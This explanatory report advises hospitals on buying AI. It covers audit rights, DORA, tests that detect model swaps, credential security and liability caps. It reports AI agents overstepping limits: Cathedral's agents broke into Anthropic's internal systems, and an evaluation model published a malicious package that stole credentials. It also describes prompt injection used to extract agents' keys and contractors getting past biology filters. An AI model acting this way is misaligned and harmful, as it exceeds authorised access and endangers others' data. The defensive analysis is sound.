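*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77 per cent as boilerplate, 5.3 per cent as terms on transparency, 3.0 per cent as terms on cybersecurity and 2.4 per cent as terms on fairness and accountability.

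The 5.3 per cent is a share of provisions, so it doesn't show how many contracts include an audit right. It comes to about 200 provisions, or slightly under one per contract. Nearly every contract might have one, or 40 contracts might have five each and the rest none. The category also combines audit rights with reporting duties, so a promise to send a quarterly report counts the same as a right to inspect the vendor's systems. A contract needs only one good audit clause, which would be a small share of the provisions in a long document.

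Kim and Kesari describe the research as ongoing, and three states may not represent the other 47. The contracts are also not independent, because Utah started many of the agreements that other states then joined. In a separate set of about 600 state AI contracts, more than four in five came through a single cooperative purchasing programme. A weak clause in one of those agreements can spread to dozens of governments.

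From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people. Kim and Kesari write that the contract had no meaningful terms on independent performance audits, and that such terms could have exposed the system's 93 per cent false-positive rate. They are probably correct, but the state might have found the problem without an audit right. If 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong, officials who checked 20 of them by hand would have found about 19 innocent people.

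### What European banks must ask for

Under the European Union's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms can't leave audit rights to negotiation. The regulation has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, insurance companies, investment firms and many other regulated firms, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

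The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires a bank and its technology supplier to put the full contract, including service levels, into one written document in a durable format. AI contracts are usually a set of web pages that the vendor can change, which probably doesn't meet that standard.

Stricter terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important" function, broadly one whose failure would stop or seriously impair the bank. Screening payments for fraud would probably qualify, while drafting advertisements would not. Cyberday's *Content library* reproduces the audit clause for these services. The clause gives the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other contract term may limit those rights in practice. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and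 the vendor can agree on a different form of assurance.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires a bank to assess, before signing, whether the vendor consents to arrangements that make audits possible, including on the vendor's premises. The bank may use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but it "shall not over time rely solely" on them. It must check that they are current and cover the systems it cares about, and it needs a contractual right to request changes to their scope. Many AI customers collect a SOC 2 report every year and do nothing else, which would put a bank in breach of these requirements.

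The bank needs a documented exit plan for each contract and has to test it periodically. The plan must account for long interruptions, poor service and unexpected termination. The European Union's *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* adds that contracts for critical functions should require a transition period during which the vendor continues the service. A hospital would have to negotiate for the same transition period.

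### Pooled audits, and whether AI vendors accept them

The Commission's regulation lets several customers of one vendor organise a joint audit, called a pooled audit. They can carry it out themselves or appoint someone to do it, and can include security testing in which specialists imitate real attackers. If 20 banks split the cost of a $300,000 audit equally, each would pay $15,000, and the vendor would host one visit instead of 20.

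Banks that pool an audit first have to agree on what to examine and who may read the results. A pooled audit is useful for checking controls that all customers share, such as how the vendor manages its employees' access, but less useful for settings that differ between customers, such as retention periods. Each bank remains responsible for its own supplier, so it has to read the findings and decide whether they are acceptable.

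A few technology companies offer standard DORA terms:

- Microsoft's *DORA-Finanzdienstleistungen-Addendum* (2024) adds terms for financial customers, but only as far as DORA applies to the customer and requires them.
- CodeRabbit's *DORA Addendum*, from a company whose AI reviews software code, links its clauses to the requirements of Article 30, including exit and transition.
- DeepL's *DORA Addendum*, from an AI translation company, focuses on non-critical functions, because DeepL generally assumes that customers use its service only for those.

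A bank has to classify the function itself rather than rely on DeepL's assumption. If it decides that it can't operate without the translations, it needs the stricter terms.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a DORA addendum, though either may sign one privately with a large bank. A bank can instead buy their models through a cloud company that offers such terms, but it has to check who runs the model. Anthropic itself operates Claude on Microsoft's cloud, so the bank should ask whether it could inspect Anthropic's systems as well as Microsoft's.

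Hospitals have no equivalent of DORA to cite, but a group of them could still ask for a pooled audit. That would greatly weaken the vendor's main objection to customer inspections, which is that it can't host thousands of them.

### Finding out which model answered

Inspecting records is a slow way to learn whether Fable 5.1 wrote this morning's discharge letters. The hospital can test the model without the vendor's help, but these tests work much better for some models than for others.

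A customer learns little by asking a model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told several models to claim to be Meta's Llama, and most of them usually did. When asked about technical details such as their size, models answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time.

A company that hosts someone else's model can save money by compressing it, which means storing its weights less precisely. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a compressed model's text from the original's, but the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research, similar classifiers were about 98 per cent accurate at telling different models apart. Customers who have only the text can therefore detect a swap to an unrelated model far more easily than a swap to a compressed version of the right one.

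Unofficial resellers pose the greatest risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 model services from three resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. The fingerprint test doesn't prove which model is running, but a drop in accuracy that large would matter to a hospital whatever the cause. A hospital that buys from Amazon is unlikely to have this problem, but one that uses a small software firm should ask where the firm gets its access.

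For open-weight models, customers have a stronger test. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies ran their own copy of the advertised model and measured how surprising each of the host's replies would be if that model had written it. They adjusted for ordinary differences in settings, then counted the replies that were still very surprising. When a host used another model for one reply in ten, the method detected this from 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. With the same number of requests, it falsely flagged honest hosts less than 7 per cent of the time. The requests cost under 16 cents. In one setting, however, the method never detected a swap to the previous release of the same model. It also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on Claude or OpenAI's closed models.

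### Detecting a change without knowing the model

A customer without the weights can still check whether a model behaves as it did last month. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave for the first word of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. When they asked four of the companies what had happened, two declined to give details and two didn't answer.

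That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI, but only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return such probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's services did not return them in March 2025. The method also can't tell whether a change comes from a new model or new hardware.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The method uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, because even a tiny change to the model can make one of them come first every time. Over 23 days, it detected eight lasting changes among 53 inexpensive services, and one host's public change log confirmed one of them. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service a year.

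A hospital couldn't run this test as designed on the newest Claude models, because the test requires setting the temperature to its minimum and those models reject changes to that setting. The test also failed on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock hides the models' reasoning and therefore their first word.

For Claude and GPT, then, the hospital has to rely mainly on tests of its own work. These tests can also reveal faults the vendor hasn't noticed. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though at their worst they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

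### When a lower score means something

Suppose a hospital checks 400 letters in October and 90 per cent pass. In November it checks another 400 and 85 per cent pass. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, it can calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, p is their average and n is the number of prompts in each run. Here p is 0.875, the bottom of the fraction is about 0.023, and z is about 2.1. By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as a real difference, because chance alone would produce one that large, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time.

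With 100 prompts in each run, the same fall gives a z of only 1.1, which could easily occur by chance. With 200, which is enough to compare a fallback model, z would be about 1.5. Even with 400 prompts per run, the hospital would detect a true fall in the pass rate from 90 to 85 per cent only a little more than half the time. It would need nearly 700 per run to detect that fall four times out of five.

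Using the same prompts in both runs takes less work than writing more, and it lets the hospital count only the letters whose result changed. If 30 letters went from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass, the pass rate has still fallen by five points, but z is (30 − 10)/√40, or about 3.2.

A hospital that ran such a comparison every week would get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that accumulates evidence over time with statistics designed for continuous checking, so users can stop testing whenever the evidence is strong enough. A simpler precaution is to repeat a failed test with new prompts before complaining to the vendor.

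A dishonest host could also recognise repeated test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues warn. The hospital can make this harder by mixing its tests with ordinary requests and replacing some of the tests each month. If it uses another AI model to mark the letters, it should check a sample by hand, because a change in scores may come from the marking rather than the writing.

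A real fall could come from a swapped model, new filters or a fault, so the contract should require the vendor to say within a few days whether it changed the model, the filters or the machines. If the hospital has a right to a fixed version, it can also ask for written confirmation that the version stayed the same.

Cai and colleagues think secure hardware could let a customer check which model is running, through the same signed statements that can show which monitoring program is running. The vendor would have to offer this, and the proof would cover only the model's identity, not the quality of its answers.

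### Checking a vendor's safety commitments

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. A hospital can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this commitment, because OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Even with every test score, an outsider couldn't work out what the decision should have been. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but customers have no such evidence about the models it approved.

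Governments are gaining more access than customers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), EU rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 set out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models. The rules cover the technical access vendors must provide, the selection of independent experts, and proceedings that can end in a fine. They also protect confidential information, so a customer such as a hospital may never see what the experts found.

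*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for private audits. Independent auditors would use non-public information to verify what AI companies claim about safety and security. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions, because tests of a single product can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

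Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and are mostly limited to judging particular systems. At level 2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. Brundage and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

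They also address a weakness of the SOC 2 model, whose findings go out of date. An audit conclusion would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if they changed. A major release or a serious incident would lead to a new review. OpenAI and Anthropic release new versions every few months or faster, so an annual report without such conditions would often describe a model that customers no longer use.

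### How much outsiders should see

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. Their case is persuasive, although some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain business from audits.

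Vendors also have good reason to limit access, because anyone who can reach a model's weights or knows the gaps in its filters is someone a thief could bribe or trick. But this objection applies only to some of what an auditor needs. For example, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release wouldn't help anyone steal the model.

To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the vendor's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest waiting periods before auditors take jobs in the industry or people from the industry become auditors. The vendor's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or an edited version.

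The strongest argument against letting individual customers inspect a vendor's systems is that they could see other customers' data. If a hospital could search Anthropic's storage, a bank's auditors could do the same and might see the hospital's patient notes. One independent auditor working for many customers exposes much less data, and searches for invented patients expose almost none.

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which can compromise the independence that makes an audit useful. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, experimenting with other ways to pay auditors, and creating a body to supervise them, similar to the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. They also recommend that governments require independent audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, so public hospitals could be among the first customers to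 benefit.

A hospital can ask the vendor who carried out its latest outside safety assessment, who paid for it and who chose the questions. It should also ask what the assessors could see and whether they could publish criticism without the vendor's approval. The vendor can answer these questions without revealing a trade secret or another customer's data.

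## Account security on both sides of the contract

A thief who steals a hospital's AI credentials can do whatever its staff could do with them, including running up the hospital's bill and, if the account stores files or old conversations, reading patient notes. Mitchell (2026) points out in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that criminals can exploit an account's trusted status as well as its data. If the vendor has vetted the hospital for security work, for example, a thief who was never vetted gets a model that refuses fewer requests.

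Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers who obtained AI credentials could sell them, run their own work at the victim's expense, and disguise their activity as the victim's. That activity is probably harder to spot on a vetted account, because the vendor already expects some hacking from it.

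The evidence that criminals want restricted models is stronger than the evidence that they have stolen vetted accounts to get them. One Russian-speaking attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse Anthropic described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos.

### Logins, API keys and agents' credentials

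A hospital has three kinds of credentials to protect. Staff have logins for a chat application or an administrator's page. The hospital's software uses an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. An AI agent may also hold passwords and keys for other systems, such as a mailbox or the patient records, and a thief who steals them can get into those systems too.

| Credential | How organisations typically lose it | What limits the loss |
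|---|---|---|
| Staff login | Phishing; malware that copies a logged-in session | Passkeys, short sessions, alerts about new logins |
| API key | Someone leaves it in published code, an app or a website | A separate key for each system, spending limits, approved network addresses |
| Agent's credentials | Hidden instructions in something the agent reads | Narrow permissions, short lifetimes, limits on outgoing traffic |

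API keys are the easiest credentials to steal in bulk. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for keys and passwords that developers had left inside. A French-speaking hacktivist scanned public software containers for AI keys, and ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks.

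Attackers can get an AI agent to reveal its credentials by planting instructions in material it processes, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker who wanted the unreleased Claude model used it on an AI company's automated testing system, which gave up the company's keys for several AI vendors. The same infrastructure was then used for similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. Other attackers used prompt injection against services running LiteLLM, a popular gateway program. A hospital that has built a gateway to switch between vendors should secure it with particular care, because someone who breaks into it may get the keys to both the main model and the fallback.

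The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to find out what their agents can reach, control the agents' credentials and monitor outgoing traffic. It also describes an incident from Anthropic's evaluations, in which a model uploaded a harmful package to a public repository of Python software and 15 outside systems downloaded it. One belonged to a security company, whose malware scanner ran the code, which then sent the company's credentials elsewhere. Keeping an API key on a machine that automatically installs outside software is therefore risky.

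Replacing keys every few months helps with forgotten keys but is too slow once an attack has started. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Whoever is on call for safety alerts should therefore be able to cancel a key and know which systems will stop working when they do.

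### OpenAI's two deadlines

In 2026, OpenAI twice tightened the sign-in rules for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced an optional setting that turns off passwords and requires passkeys or physical security keys. From 1 June, individual members who used the company's most capable and permissive cyber models had to turn the setting on.

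According to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, all individual members of the programme had to use a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. This kind of passkey is stored on a physical key that the user plugs in or taps against a phone. Members who didn't comply kept ChatGPT but went back to the standard models. Yubico makes these keys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a discount, but members can use any compatible brand.

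When a user registers a passkey, the device creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it sends to OpenAI. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key.

The browser ties the passkey to the web address where the user registered it. If a phishing email leads a doctor to a convincing copy of the login page at a slightly different address, the browser finds no passkey for that address and the login fails. The doctor could still type a password or a texted code into the fake page, and the thief could immediately use it on the real one.

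Both deadlines required this protection against phishing, and the September rule added protection against copying. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, so a thief who takes over that account may get the passkey too. Nobody can copy or extract a hardware-backed passkey remotely, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys. Hardware-backed passkeys also make it harder to sell a vetted account, since the seller would have to mail the buyer a physical key.

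Passkeys protect the login, but malware can copy the session token that the browser stores to keep a user logged in afterward. Anthropic found criminals who offered discounted access to AI models and infected their customers' computers with programs that stole these tokens. If a victim reset the account, the program took the next token. Shorter sessions, which OpenAI's setting also imposes, reduce how long a stolen token works but don't remove the malware.

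A Russian espionage group also got into cloud email accounts through "device code" phishing. The attacker starts a login on their own machine and persuades the victim to approve it on the genuine website. A passkey may not help, because the victim is on the right site. A hospital whose staff don't need device code logins should turn them off.

Passkeys don't protect API keys. A hospital could give every employee a hardware security key and still see its account's reputation damaged because a contractor published an API key with old code.

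### What an organisation attests

Organisations with trusted access can use their own login system instead of OpenAI's setting. With single sign-on, a doctor logs in through the hospital's system, which confirms the doctor's identity to OpenAI. The hospital must attest that this process includes phishing-resistant authentication. For many hospitals this is the only choice, because OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security* lists the setting as unavailable for enterprise-managed accounts.

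The attestation is an institutional commitment, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any inspection to verify it. A hospital can easily make it in good faith and be wrong. It may have issued security keys to everyone but left texted codes switched on for people who forget theirs, which a thief will use instead. Before signing, someone should try to log in to a test account without a key, including by calling the hospital's help desk and claiming to have lost it. If the attestation is found to be false after a theft, the hospital will be in a poor position to argue about who pays.

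### Locked out

OpenAI's setting disables account recovery by email and text message, and OpenAI's support staff can't reset a login for a user who has turned the setting on. It blocks these routes because a thief who controls a victim's email, or who is persuasive on the telephone, can often use them to get in without attacking the login. However, blocking them also means that honest users can lose their accounts permanently.

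Each user needs at least two ways to sign in, one of which must work across devices, and gets a set of single-use recovery keys. Someone who loses all their sign-in methods can enter a recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours for the account to open. A user who has lost the recovery keys as well may never get back in.

The delay presumably gives the real owner time to notice that someone else is trying to recover the account, but it is a long time for someone who is supposed to be responding to an attack. A second hardware key kept in a different building costs little and avoids most of the problem. The hospital should also have more than one approved person for any urgent job.

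Single sign-on makes an organisation less exposed to lockout because its own staff can issue a replacement key, but it also makes the help desk the obvious target. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used phone calls and other tricks to get employees to let them into company systems. The hospital should require staff to collect a new key in person, or have a manager confirm the request over a phone number already on file.

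### Knowing the person and protecting the login

Biometric Update distinguishes identity proofing from passkeys, two controls that are easy to confuse. Identity proofing connects a real person to an account when they apply for vetted access, while a passkey protects the account at each later login.

An identity check can work when login security fails, and the reverse is also true. A dishonest applicant with a real passport and a hardware key passes both checks, and the key then protects a criminal's account. If an honest applicant passes the identity check but logs in with a reused password, the vendor can't be sure that the same person is sending later requests.

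Attackers also target identity proofing. The attacker who stole keys from the AI company's testing system also sent people to fake identity-check pages that relayed everything to the real service. The victims completed a real check, and the attacker captured their documents and the verified session. An attacker can therefore control an approved account from its first day. A vendor can reduce this risk by registering the hardware key during the identity check, so that a captured session is useless without the key.

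### The intrusion at Anthropic

The hospital's precautions do not protect information the vendor holds about it. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws.

Cathedral put the time at under 12 hours, but Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that this covers only the successful phase. Anthropic says the researchers had already spent several days trying unsuccessfully to break into its own software. They then turned to flaws in other companies' products that Anthropic used for sales and administration.

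According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting, adds that these systems held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach customers' prompts, Claude's replies, source code or model weights.

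Cathedral and Anthropic disagree more about what the intrusion meant than about what it exposed. Cathedral presented it as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires researchers to report any data they access inadvertently. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to the absolute minimum.

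Cathedral and Anthropic each had reasons to describe the incident in their own favor. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic sells a service that depends on customers trusting it with their data. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at Cognition, who reviewed the report for the Post. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that connected third-party applications are a risk for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

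Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It kept the affected software switched off until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. That is a decent response, though "some" implies that the monitoring missed other activity. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) points out that nobody has named the software involved, so a hospital can't check whether it uses the same products.

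Exposed contact details can be a security risk even without patient notes. A criminal who knows who runs the hospital's Claude account, and which address Anthropic uses for them, can send a convincing email about a suspended account. After any such exposure, the hospital should warn its administrators and have them open the vendor's site themselves instead of following a link. It should also check whether the vendor's SOC 2 report covers sales and support software.

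### Restricted models reached through contractors

The clearest documented cases of unauthorized access to restricted models involve the vendor's contractors. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of an online forum had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to Project Glasswing. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to locate the model. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

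Anthropic later described a similar case in its August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few workers at data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. This may be the same incident as the earlier case, though the two accounts differ on how the people got in.

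Ninety minutes is fast, but that time is counted from the tip. The weeks before the tip matter more to a buyer, because a vendor's speed after discovering a problem is weak evidence of how quickly it discovers problems.

The same risk report disclosed that about 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms had used models without the biology filters for eleven months. Outside companies had vetted them, and many of those companies had screening too weak to stop even the less capable attackers. Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, a hospital that has submitted its security plans and staff identity documents to qualify for vetted access can fairly ask how the vendor's own contractors are screened.

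### When a key is stolen

Suppose a thief finds an API key in an old version of a hospital's app. The hospital normally spends $200 a day on the API. The thief runs up $5,000 a day in charges and, like the criminals in Anthropic's case, keeps going for three weeks. The bill for the thief's use comes to $105,000.

A vendor is likely to start by saying that the customer pays for everything done with its key, which is partly reasonable because the vendor can't stop a hospital from publishing its key. But the vendor can see spending jump to 26 times its usual level, and it profits from the extra use if it does nothing. A reasonable compromise would have the hospital pay for stolen use up to a fixed amount, perhaps a week's normal spending, as long as it had followed agreed precautions. The vendor would write off the rest, including any stolen use after the hospital reported the theft. If the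 key leaked from the vendor's systems, the vendor should pay for all the stolen use.

A spending limit is the simplest precaution, but with a limit of $400 a day, the thief could use up the allowance before the doctors arrive, and no letters would go out until the next day. The hospital should therefore set an alert well below the limit and give the records software its own key and allowance.

If the thief attacked other organisations, money may be the smaller problem. The contract should state that a thief's actions don't count as a breach of the usage policy by the hospital, again provided the hospital took the agreed precautions. The hospital will also need evidence that it wasn't responsible. If the vendor keeps no data under a zero data retention arrangement, it may have no prompts to examine, so the hospital's own logs could be the only record.

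Each side should have a deadline for reporting security incidents to the other. The hospital could promise to report a stolen credential within four hours of confirming it, to a vendor contact available at night. The vendor should report a breach of its own systems within 24 hours, and the clause should cover contact details and account records as well as prompts and replies. A clause limited to "customer content" might not have applied to the Cathedral intrusion. European law normally gives a hospital 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify its regulator, so the vendor needs to state in its first message whose data was involved, or when it will know.

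When a thief has only an API key, the vendor can often cancel that key instead of suspending anyone. But it has good reason to suspend the whole account if the thief has taken over an administrator's login, because an administrator can create new keys. Anthropic saw attackers do this in victims' cloud accounts to keep their access after the victims replaced the stolen credentials. The hospital can make a narrow suspension more practical by using separate accounts for security testing and discharge letters.

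Restoring access should depend on steps that both sides have agreed beforehand. The hospital would cancel the stolen credentials, sign everyone out, and delete any keys, users or permissions that the thief added. Once the hospital confirms this in writing, the vendor should restore ordinary access within one working day. Restoring access to a model with fewer restrictions might reasonably take longer, but the hospital should not have to apply for vetting again, as some individual Daybreak Blue users had to after OpenAI's verification fault.

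## How far a vendor's promise can be enforced

A vendor's promise to restore a hospital's account within one working day is worth little if the vendor can ignore it without consequences. The hospital's options if the vendor breaks its promise depend on where the vendor made it and on a few clauses near the end of the contract that are easy to skip.

### Promises ranked by strength

The table runs from the weakest kind of promise to the strongest. The copyright example comes from OpenAI's May 2025 agreement.

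| Kind of promise | Real example | Who can change it | What the customer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | OpenAI planned to publish a white paper on Private Safety Processing in September 2026 | The vendor, at any time | Complain or buy elsewhere |
| Policy page | Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a public model | The vendor, by editing the page | Much the same, though a dated copy helps |
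| Contract term | Anthropic may not train models on customers' content | The vendor, normally on 30 days' notice | Claim damages, up to a limit |
| Term with a remedy | OpenAI covers customers whom somebody sues for copyright infringement over a model's output, with no limit on the amount | OpenAI, but it needs the customer's written agreement for any material cut | Pass the claim to OpenAI |
| Legal duty | European law requires companies that process personal data for a customer to allow audits | Legislators | Go to the regulator or a court |
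| Technical arrangement | Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep stored prompts in their own cloud account under their own keys | The customer has to take part | Withdraw the key |

The ranking is rough. A legal duty that no regulator enforces may do less for a hospital than a small automatic payment. Technical arrangements are strong but narrow, since holding the keys to stored prompts does not keep the model available. Remedies can also have exclusions. OpenAI's copyright protection does not cover output that somebody has modified, so a hospital that edits an AI-written patient leaflet, as it should, may lose the cover.

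A buyer can often make a promise more enforceable. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice becomes a contract term if the hospital gets it written into a signed agreement. It becomes a term with a remedy if Anthropic also agrees to pay a fixed sum for each day of notice it fails to give. A fixed sum spares the hospital from proving what the missing days cost.

To enforce a promise that isn't in a vendor's standard terms, a buyer needs it in a signed agreement. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, replace all other understandings between the two sides, and any change except Anthropic's own updates needs both signatures.

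### Which document prevails

A promise in one document may conflict with a rule in another. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, the main agreement and the policies. But in the OpenAI Service terms of November 2026, the company states that those terms override the customer's agreement if the two conflict. If a hospital's signed order form allowed it to analyse ECG traces in ChatGPT for Healthcare, which the Service terms forbid, each side could cite a document in its favour. The hospital would have a good argument, because it negotiated the order form specifically. It would do better to add a sentence to the order form giving that form priority over the Service terms, including later versions.

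Anthropic's terms don't rank its documents in order of precedence. They also provide that neither side counts as the drafter. Courts often read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, and this provision is meant to deny the customer that advantage.

The vendor can also change the documents later. *Change record* (2026), from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists changes to OpenAI's Service terms on 2 June, 13 June and 11 September 2026. The November update was the fourth change in under six months. ConductAtlas rated the 2 June and September changes as minor, but someone at the hospital still has to read each change to find out whether it matters.

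Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" whether an update to the terms materially affects the customer. If it does, the customer normally gets 30 days' notice. If not, the update applies as soon as OpenAI posts it. Even a signed order form doesn't protect the customer from updates for features launched after signing. The new terms for such a feature apply from the customer's first use, so an employee could change the customer's contract just by trying the feature. Administrators can avoid this by keeping new features off until someone has read the terms.

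Anthropic's 30 days' notice has an exception too. Updates that respond to a change in law or regulation take effect immediately.

### A liability cap and a plausible loss

Both vendors limit what they pay for a broken promise to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. For a hospital that buys directly from Anthropic and spends $200 a day, that limit is $73,000. If the hospital's doctors draft 400 letters a day and Anthropic stores the prompts for 30 days, the stored data covers up to 12,000 patients.

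In a hypothetical case, an error by Anthropic exposes a hospital's data on 12,000 patients. The hospital spends $30 per patient, or $360,000, on writing to them, answering their calls and paying for credit monitoring. It spends another $140,000 on lawyers and investigators.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hospital's loss | $500,000 |
| Most that Anthropic would owe after a full year | $73,000 |
| Most that Anthropic would owe after 90 days | $18,000 |

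The hospital would recover at most 15 per cent of its loss, and less than 4 per cent if it had been a customer for only 90 days. It might not get even that, because Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, and the two sides could argue for months over whether credit monitoring counts as an indirect loss.

OpenAI's May 2025 terms are a little better because they allow claims for indirect losses if OpenAI breaks its confidentiality or security promises. The same 12-month limit applies to these claims unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The January 2026 version still generally excludes indirect losses, and an AI-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same 12-month limit.

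The hospital should ask for a separate, higher liability limit for data breaches. It should be a fixed sum, because the loss depends on the number of patients and has little to do with the hospital's AI bill. Even a limit of five times the annual fees would leave $135,000 uncovered. The vendor will object, fairly, that one breach could affect every customer at once. If it promised $1 million each to 10,000 customers, it could owe $10 billion for a single mistake. The hospital will therefore probably have to insure itself against most of the loss.

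Collecting the money also takes time. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of informal talks before either side can begin arbitration, which takes place in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin. Customers can't bring a class action. A claim worth at most $73,000 may not cover the legal fees.

### When the only remedy is to leave

For some broken promises, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. OpenAI's May 2025 terms give the customer five business days to do so if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures. The period starts when OpenAI updates the measures, so a hospital that notices the change a week later has missed the deadline.

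Customers who dislike a change in OpenAI's terms seem to have little recourse. OpenAI tells them they can stop using the service or terminate under the agreement's termination section, but that section covers only insolvency and serious breaches that the other side fails to fix. A hospital that objects to the new terms could stop using the service and still owe its minimum commitment.

The right to terminate also gives a hospital little leverage if it has no good replacement for the vendor's product. If its only working fallback is a template for writing letters by hand, the vendor has no reason to take a threat to terminate seriously.

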